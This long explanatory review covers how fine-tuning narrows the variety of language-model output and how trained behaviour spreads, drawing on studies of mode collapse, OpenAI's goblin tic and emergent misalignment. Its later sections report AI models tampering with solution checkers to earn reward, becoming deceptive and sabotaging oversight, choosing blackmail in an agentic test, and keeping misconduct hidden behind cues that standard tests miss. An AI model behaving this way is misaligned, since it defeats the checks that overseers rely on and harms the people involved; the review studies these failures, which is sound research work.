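To detect these errors, the researchers measured how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. Many of the features turned out not to be unique to the chat model. Replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text largely avoided the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the revised method found chat-specific features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

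A new feature is mainly useful for suggesting what to test. If the feature is for refusal, researchers can write prompts that activate it, sample answers from both models and count the refusals. The feature alone doesn't show how often a model refuses, because a model can have a refusal feature and rarely refuse.

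## Where models lose variety during fine-tuning

Comparing the variety of a model's answers at each saved checkpoint can show which stage of training reduced it. People began debating diversity collapse in chatbots without this comparison, and at first they blamed the wrong method.

### A collapse blamed on RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as Janus, compares OpenAI's davinci, an original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later version fine-tuned to follow instructions. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?", it replied almost every time that the question had no single answer, even at temperature 1. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

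Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the answers soon became incoherent. To see why, suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.95%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.05%. At a temperature of 1.9, the top token falls to 23%, but the sensible alternatives rise to only 6% in total, and the nonsensical tokens make up the remaining 71%.

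Janus also changed the answer about bugs partway through and let text-davinci-002 continue. After one quite large change, the model wrote a few sentences that fitted the new text, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before. Janus called such endings attractors and had not found any in the base model.

Janus first suspected that OpenAI's training data had taught the model a stock reply to controversial questions, and "Are bugs real?" resembles one. That would be a shallow pattern, triggered by the form of the question. But the model also kept giving the same ending to a spoof forum story about a lawyer who represents a chatbot, and the training data was unlikely to include such stories.

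Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but later learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, and added a correction. According to a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. Some of these may have come from RLHF models, so RLHF could still have contributed indirectly. The correction doesn't change what Janus observed, but it removes the reason for blaming RLHF in particular.

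The follow-up tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model didn't favour 97. Across four prompts that asked for a random number, neither fine-tuning method consistently lowered entropy below the base model's. The follow-up also found that davinci often gave the lawyer story the same ending, although this was at a temperature of only 0.3.

Readers raised two objections. One was that davinci was the wrong base model for the comparison, because OpenAI had built both fine-tuned models on code-davinci-002. The follow-up added code-davinci-002 and reported little change. The other objection was that next-token entropy can miss similarities between whole answers. For example, OpenAI had once trained a model to write cheerful text, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties whatever the prompt.

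The second objection is more serious. Next-token entropy works for a random number, which is a single token, but it can't show whether a model writes the same poem every time. The reader who raised the objection found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's, though that was one person's impression.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's base model LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts. They used SFT first, then RLHF with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They also tested best-of-16, which samples 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF but doesn't change the language model's parameters, so comparing the two helps separate the effects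 of the reward model from those of reinforcement learning.

The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A classifier of logical content showed no meaningful difference in variety between the two models' summaries.

They then compared summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. The RLHF model's summaries were again less varied than the SFT model's, though the gap was much smaller. This suggests that the RLHF model had learned a style that it used whatever the post was about. Best-of-16 summaries were about as varied as SFT's or more so, in both wording and meaning. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain the common style, and reinforcement learning must have contributed to it.

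Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, reduced both quality and variety in these experiments. At the optimum, a larger β would bring the model closer to its SFT version and restore variety, so this result is a sign that training didn't reach the optimum.

Kirk and colleagues also tested how well the models performed when conditions changed, with GPT-4 judging each answer against a reference. For summarisation, they switched from Reddit posts to news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RLHF and then SFT, and all three got worse by about the same amount on the news articles. For instruction following, they tested existing models that other researchers had trained. The RLHF model's performance fell much less than the SFT model's on the hardest new test, where each instruction contained several steps that often built on one another, so what the RLHF model had learned was deeper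 relative to that change.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that RLHF trades variety for better generalisation, but they found the two effects in different tasks. In summarisation, RLHF reduced variety, and its performance fell as much as SFT's when the conditions changed, although it still scored higher. In instruction-following, RLHF handled the hardest change better, but initial tests found no meaningful difference in variety. The researchers suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, don't work well on long answers. If so, RLHF may have reduced variety in instruction-following too, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

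### Three training lines from one base model

Kirk and colleagues measured variety from the SFT model onwards, so they couldn't tell how much SFT itself had removed. Karouzos and colleagues could, because their 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 include the base model. All the checkpoints have 7 billion parameters, and they belong to three lines of training:

- **Think** learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
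- **Instruct** answers directly. It starts from the Think model after SFT, then goes through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in the kind of task rewarded or the length of training.

The 15 tasks included summarising, coding, mathematics, story writing and questions about values. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety and averaged over the tasks:

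| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full lines, most of the loss of variety happened during SFT. DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. By the end, the two lines had almost the same amount.

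The figure of −38 for Instruct reflects two rounds of SFT. Instruct starts from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and its own SFT stage brought 24 points back. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources caused the recovery. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the recovery also reflects the effect of further training on a collapsed model. Training the base model separately on each dataset would be a cleaner test.

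The loss of variety also differed widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from Instruct, compared with 5% on average. The Think line, whose SFT examples came from only two models, lost almost 80% of its variety on questions about values and common misconceptions, its largest drop.

RL-Zero kept most of its variety but improved much less than Think. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think, and their stories were no better than the base model's. The type of reward also affected variety. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while the versions rewarded for working code kept 88%.

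None of these stages is RLHF. The reinforcement learning stage uses verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so the small changes in the table don't show that learning from human feedback is harmless to variety. DPO is the closest to RLHF because it trains on preference pairs, but language models supplied at least some of those preferences.

Both results can therefore be right, even though Kirk and colleagues found a large loss of variety after SFT and Karouzos and colleagues found most of the loss during SFT. The SFT data may explain part of the difference. Kirk and colleagues used summaries that accompanied about 120,000 Reddit posts, presumably written by many different people, so their SFT model probably had more variety left for RLHF to remove than a model trained to imitate two other models.

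Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. This probably narrowed the base model's answers more than those of the fine-tuned models, which were already concentrated. The gap in variety between them could therefore be larger in ordinary use than in the table.

### Wording and the first few tokens

The Olmo models lost variety mostly in meaning. On story prompts, the Think line's stories became more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. Its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

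*LLM Probability Concentration* seems to contradict this, because it reports that fine-tuned models have far fewer choices of wording. Yang, Li and Holtzman measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in an answer. If H is the entropy of whole answers and N is their length in tokens, then

branching factor = e^(H/N)

A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2.

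The researchers compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Overall, the chat versions' branching factors were lower by a factor of two to five. The gap was widest at the beginning of answers, where in one case the base model's branching factor was 12 and the chat model's was 1.2. If those values held for the first five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 plausible openings and the chat model two or three.

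Differences in method could explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and measured the choice at each token, while Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and counted distinct phrases in the finished answers. Base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, as davinci did in the follow-up to Janus's post, and repetition lowers the count of distinct phrases. Repetition in the base model's stories may therefore partly explain its low score for wording.

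The openings also seem to narrow what follows. When Yang and colleagues began a base model's answer with a few words in the style of a chat model, its branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that fine-tuning mainly makes a model choose openings such as "Sure", and that these lead to predictable text even in the base model. Because they compared only base and finished models, their results can't show whether the model learned these openings during SFT or at a later stage.

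### How much of the loss matters

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, a model that always answers "probably" is better than one that says "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest. A fair test therefore has to separate variety among good answers from variety among bad ones.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks where a program can check the answers, first among all 16 answers to each prompt and then among the correct ones only. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the first figure from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.20 to 0.08. The second fall, 0.12, is 60% of the first, 0.20, so the researchers would count 60% of the lost variety as genuine narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of mistakes.

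| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following instructions about format (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

The HumanEval figure may be too low, because it comes from a measure designed for ordinary sentences. When the researchers compared the structure of the programs instead, they found that Think's correct solutions were quite similar.

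Sampling many answers and taking the most common one can improve accuracy, but only if the answers differ, so models gain less from it when their correct answers become less varied. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, although Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and Think when the researchers stopped it from writing out its reasoning, because both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and taking the most common answer raised its score by 15 points and Think's by 7.

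In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 controversial questions and 50 requests for information or advice, none of which have answers a program can check. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers to the same question shared about twice as much vocabulary with one another as the base model's did. The chat model's answers were also longer, at 412 words on average compared with 37, and GPT-4 rated them far more helpful.

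The researchers then checked whether the chat model had lost useful content. For each chat-model answer, they sampled five base-model answers and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each one was and how much of it the chat model's answer covered. Base-model answers with much new content tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones tended to repeat what the chat model had said. Lake and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly removed poor answers and combined the good ones. On controversial questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides.

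Less variety between a chat model's answers is defensible when someone wants information, since one answer with five useful suggestions is more convenient than five answers with one each. That defence doesn't work for stories or random numbers, because one story or number can't contain the others. Presenting both sides isn't always an improvement either. One of the controversial questions was about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and a model that gives both sides comes close to treating a settled question as open.

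The measurements are also open to some doubt. GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and coverage, and it may prefer answers written in the style of a chatbot. The base model received only the question, which often produces text that isn't an answer. When the researchers added a few example answers to the prompt, GPT-4's average helpfulness rating for the base model on the controversial questions rose from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5. Its answers were still more varied than those of the chat model, which was rated 4.8 for helpfulness. Part of the apparent gain in quality therefore came from showing the model what an answer looks like, and the examples reduced variety less than fine-tuning did.

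### Similar answers from different companies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that asking several chatbots the same question may add less variety than expected. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each. They measured similarity with an embedding model, on which identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

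These scores are hard to interpret unless we know how similar two answers to the same request usually are. Jiang and colleagues reported that unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two descriptions of a phone case will be more alike than that. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) identified pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.71, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The lowest average similarity between models from different companies is therefore about what we would expect from answers with different ideas.

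Some of the effect remained under this stricter comparison, since the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody had collected people's answers to the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the similarity is specific to models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* did compare models with people and found that a model's answers were more alike than people's, but that result concerns repeated answers from a single model.

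The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues put a similar request to 15 newer models and had another model label the 750 answers. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%, and some answers offered several metaphors. In answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, so the original description of two groups was wrong, but they were at least as concentrated as it implied. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

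Neither study shows that fine-tuning caused the similarity, because neither compared the chatbots with their base models. Rivers are a common metaphor for time in ordinary writing, so a base model might often use them too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text from one another's models, but the researchers can't check this without training details.

The rare metaphors show that the models can still produce alternatives. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Janus had also found that text-davinci-002 gave much more evenly spread random numbers when prompted to act as a Python interpreter. Karouzos and colleagues, however, concluded that collapse can't be fixed at inference time alone, because stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning lowered accuracy without restoring variety. That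 shows that the reasoning format didn't cause the collapse, but other changes to the prompt might still restore variety.

### A study that found no effect on style

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) concluded that RLHF doesn't move models' style further from human writing, which seems to conflict with most of this evidence. He compared how often 24 features of style, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in human writing and in the output of 17 models. Most models used headings and lists far more often than people do, and semicolons far less often. He based his conclusion about RLHF on the differences between base and fine-tuned versions, which weren't statistically significant.

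That conclusion rests on four pairs of models:

| Model | Change in average overuse after fine-tuning | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +174% | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | +138% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14% | 0.89 |

A p-value of 0.26 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time, not that there is no difference. Overuse more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and the test probably failed to detect this because the averages depend heavily on a few features. Headings alone account for more than four-fifths of the fine-tuned OLMo model's average. Mahapatra describes only the two Llama pairs as trained with RLHF, and overuse rose sharply in one and fell slightly in the other.

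The study also differed from the others in comparing each model's style with human writing, rather than comparing the model's answers with one another. A model could put headings in every answer and still offer a different idea each time. It could also write like a person but always compare time to a river, so fine-tuning could reduce variety even if it had no effect on style.

Whether fine-tuning makes a stylistic habit more or less common may also depend on the developer. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics and found that fine-tuning reduced formatting marks from 28 to 5 and eliminated em dashes. An OpenAI model in the same study used about 14 em dashes per thousand words. The Llama result is weak evidence, though, because the base model used only about four em dashes in all ten essays.

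## When trained behaviour spreads to other situations

Kirk and colleagues used RLHF to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and it learned a style that it used whatever the post was about. A trained behaviour can also spread much further, to situations where developers never rewarded it, or fail to appear in situations where they wanted it.

### Why a reward in one situation affects another

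Training adjusts parameters that all prompts share, and it doesn't specify which feature of the situation mattered. Suppose a developer rewards jokes, but only in conversations that begin with a request to be playful. A model could learn to joke only when asked to be playful, or to joke all the time, and both rules would earn the same reward in training.

A model with two parameters shows what training might do in this case. Let the log-odds of a joke be a + b × n, where n is 1 if the prompt asks for playfulness and 0 if it doesn't. Every training prompt has n = 1, so raising a or b has the same effect on the reward, and training raises both equally. If the log-odds of a joke on playful prompts rise by 2, a and b each rise by 1, so the log-odds on ordinary prompts also rise by 1. If 1% of answers to ordinary prompts contained jokes before training, 2.7% would afterwards, even though training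 included no ordinary prompts. Adding ordinary prompts and penalising jokes in the answers to them would limit the rise in a, so more of the change would come from b.

### OpenAI's goblins

A real case of this kind began with complaints that GPT-5.1, a model used in ChatGPT, was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors.

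Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of them came from "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. It added instructions to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so it used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had made it worse. It compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Like the reward models that favour length or agreement, it favoured something nobody had intended to reward.

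OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. In the two-parameter model, that would happen if almost all of the change were in the parameter a, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

The habit could then spread through the training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for SFT, and many examples in GPT-5.5's SFT data contained goblins or gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

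OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun. OpenAI also instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

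The account gives good evidence that the reward favoured creature words and that the habit of using them appeared outside the Nerdy personality. It gives weaker evidence that the reward caused the habit to appear there, because something else in the same training run could have raised mentions of creatures everywhere. Repeating the training without the reward would test this, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a run.

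OpenAI also gives no absolute rates. A rise of 175% could mean that mentions of goblins went from one answer in a million to 2.75 in a million, or from one in a hundred to 2.75 in a hundred. Outside researchers can't work out the missing figures because OpenAI didn't release the outputs or the training data. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was based on human judgements, so this may not be a case of RLHF in the strict sense.

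Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) publicly reproduced part of this process in *Countdown-Code*, using a task where a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the solution. Tampering is an example of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. Models learned to tamper when as few as 1% of the SFT examples showed it. Later reinforcement learning made tampering more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

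### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also spread harmful behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They used SFT, not RLHF, so the result doesn't show that human feedback has this effect.

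*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original figures. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of general questions, and to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause. One had the same requests with secure code, and the other had the same insecure code but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model misaligned on the general questions, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough. It seemed to matter that the assistant was harming someone who hadn't asked for flaws.

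Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with other kinds of bad answers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every incorrect dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching datasets of correct advice didn't. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

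Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini, by using another model to reward incorrect answers. Because a reward is a single number and contains much less information than an example answer, they suspected that training had drawn on something already in the model instead of teaching it misconduct in detail. This experiment is closer to RLHF, but no developer would deliberately reward bad advice. In their tests, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, though it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

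Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on such quick recoveries from emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

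Dubiński and colleagues found another reason for caution, which is that misalignment can disappear from standard tests and remain in prompts that resemble the training data. They tested several treatments that seemed to work:

| Model and training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fishing |
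| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation | below 0.4% | 25.0% when asked to answer as Python text |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless examples | near 0% | 0.41% when asked to answer as Python text |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% when the prompt mentions a class |

The last row shows that one of the original controls was less reassuring than it had seemed, at least for GPT-4.1, though the corresponding figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. The third row is more encouraging, because further training on harmless examples removed most of the misalignment even when the cue was present.

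The cues also brought out misconduct outside code and recipes. The model trained on fish recipes could give a harmful answer to someone who was bored on a fishing trip. Its good conduct was therefore a pattern that held on every standard question but failed when conditions changed slightly.

### Safety training that stays in chat

RLHF can leave a similar gap when developers use it to correct a model's behaviour. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking during the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its products, and had then begun to misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave the models RLHF safety training on prompts resembling ordinary chat, and tested them in chat and on agentic tasks, where a model takes actions such as running programs.

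According to Dubiński and colleagues' account of the study, misconduct disappeared from the chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on the agentic ones. If a model had misbehaved in 40% of attempts on an agentic test before RLHF and 70% of that misconduct remained, it would still have misbehaved in 28% of attempts. The training partly carried over to agentic tasks, removing at least 30% of the misconduct, but someone who tested the model only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

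Anthropic's ordinary safety training had a similar limitation. According to its Alignment Science blog, nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour consisted of chat without tools. Anthropic later added tool descriptions to these conversations and varied the instructions given to the model. This substantially reduced misconduct on agentic tests, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools did not help answer them. The good behaviour the model had learned apparently depended partly on the absence of tools.

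One of those tests gives a model an opportunity to blackmail someone. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of attempts, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. But Anthropic warns that training directly on situations like those in a test can suppress misconduct there without improving behaviour elsewhere, so a score of zero on a known test can mislead.

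MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to prevent the misconduct from spreading. Their method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that permits the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model that reward hacking is acceptable on this task. Developers leave it out when they use the model. The idea is that models have learned from text to associate cheating with bad character, but this association doesn't extend to cheating with permission. The method cut misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

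*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces both main results with a simple public training task. Reward hacking made models more misaligned, and inoculation prompting reduced this, as did closing the loopholes in the task. The researchers also tried to replace the prompt with a belief that would have the same protective effect, by fine-tuning a model on documents written to instil it. The model seemed to hold the belief when tested, but reward hacking still made it misaligned. Its answers about the belief were evidently a poor guide to whether the belief would affect what it learned next.

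Inoculation prompting can leave behaviour tied to a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never said they were Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it if the question used the same formatting as the training data. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character, so they were responding to the words of the instruction more than its meaning.

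These experiments used SFT, and the method may work better in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it has written itself. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, but they trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by itself or by another model. When they later repeated the instruction from training, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of general questions if it had learned from its own answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data also helped.

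### A shared persona

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can lead it to praise Nazis. To explain this, Wang and colleagues propose that base-model training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers makes the malicious characters more active, because imitating them makes those answers more probable, and the model then behaves like them in other situations.

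To look for such characters, the researchers broke GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and found those that had become more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They steered the models by adding multiples of a feature's direction to the models' activations. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were incorrect, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level.

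If this explanation is right, the same features should control misalignment in other models, and they should come from text about such characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Searching a million web documents for text related to these features turned up recurring stories about villains and domination.

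Steering shows that a feature can cause misalignment, but not that it accounts for all the misalignment that fine-tuning produces. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona explanation also doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be or whether the character will explain everything the model does. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets led to different kinds of misconduct. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, for example, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

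### A simpler solution

Another explanation is that misbehaving everywhere is easier to learn than misbehaving in one area, because it takes a smaller change to the parameters. In the two-parameter model, raising a and b by 1 each gives a total squared change of 1² + 1² = 2. A change confined to playful prompts would have to raise b by 2 and leave a alone, for a total of 2² = 4.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes how they had to add a KL penalty that preserved the model's behaviour in other areas to get a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well.

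If this explanation is right, ordinary training should rarely reach the narrow solution by itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for that solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which change the size of the adjustments during training. No schedule produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and was clearly better behaved elsewhere. This is only weak support for the explanation, because the researchers tried one model, one dataset and a limited range of schedules.

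Simplicity could also explain why mixing in harmless examples leaves misalignment tied to a cue. Misbehaving everywhere no longer fits the training data, so the model has to learn when to misbehave. But this explanation doesn't predict which questions will be affected most when the training data contain only bad examples.

### Similar prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that the model already represented in a similar way to the training prompts. For each of 12 combinations of model and training data, they recorded the activations that 822 test prompts produced before fine-tuning and measured how far these were from the average for the training prompts. Another model then rated the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for how harmful or malicious they were.

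The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and rating was −0.73, compared with close to zero before fine-tuning. This figure overstates the relationship for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the ratings of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the best result. Zhang and colleagues had more modest results, with activations from before fine-tuning explaining 20% to 50% of the variation in how well behaved the answers to different questions were after fine-tuning.

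Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for instance by turning medical advice into Python functions. This cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the content had simply led the model to play a villain, changing the format shouldn't have had such a large effect.

The researchers tested the persona explanation more directly by telling models to be evil, without fine-tuning them. If fine-tuning simply made models adopt an evil persona, the two methods should have produced similar patterns. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and rating was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the evil instruction. But results with the evil instruction varied widely between models. For Olmo 3.1, the correlation was about −0.65 with either method.

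Another result counts against a single misalignment direction common to all datasets. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo 3.1 gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction associated with its own misalignment cut this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Different datasets could still activate several persona features to different degrees, as Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

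Li and colleagues found that adding random tokens to the end of a question, or rephrasing it, could make the answers much better or worse, and that distance hardly predicted which. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's earlier ratings predicted this better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but fitting it requires testing the model first.

The three explanations mostly answer different questions, so they can all be partly right. Persona features describe what changes inside the model, simplicity suggests why training makes a broad change, and similarity helps predict where the change will appear. The cue experiments fit a combination of persona and similarity, since resemblance to the training data brought out misconduct on many subjects. But Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used only SFT, so it remains to be tested whether similarity predicts where behaviour learned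 through RLHF will spread. OpenAI could test this by checking whether the goblins became most common, outside the Nerdy personality, on the prompts most like those in the Nerdy training data.

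## How much of the model fine-tuning changes

How far a trained behaviour spreads may depend on how much of the model the training changed. Researchers often call the effects of fine-tuning shallow, but they can mean that only a few words in each answer change, that only a small part of the network changes, or that the model gains no new abilities. One of these can be true without the others. For example, training could adjust every weight in the model and still change only one word in each answer, and that word could determine whether the model refuses or helps.

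### A few words in each answer

In the 2023 paper *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues got good results by fine-tuning a base model on only 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama 2 7B Chat with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 instructions with greedy decoding. At each point in an answer, they gave the base model the same instruction and partial answer, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

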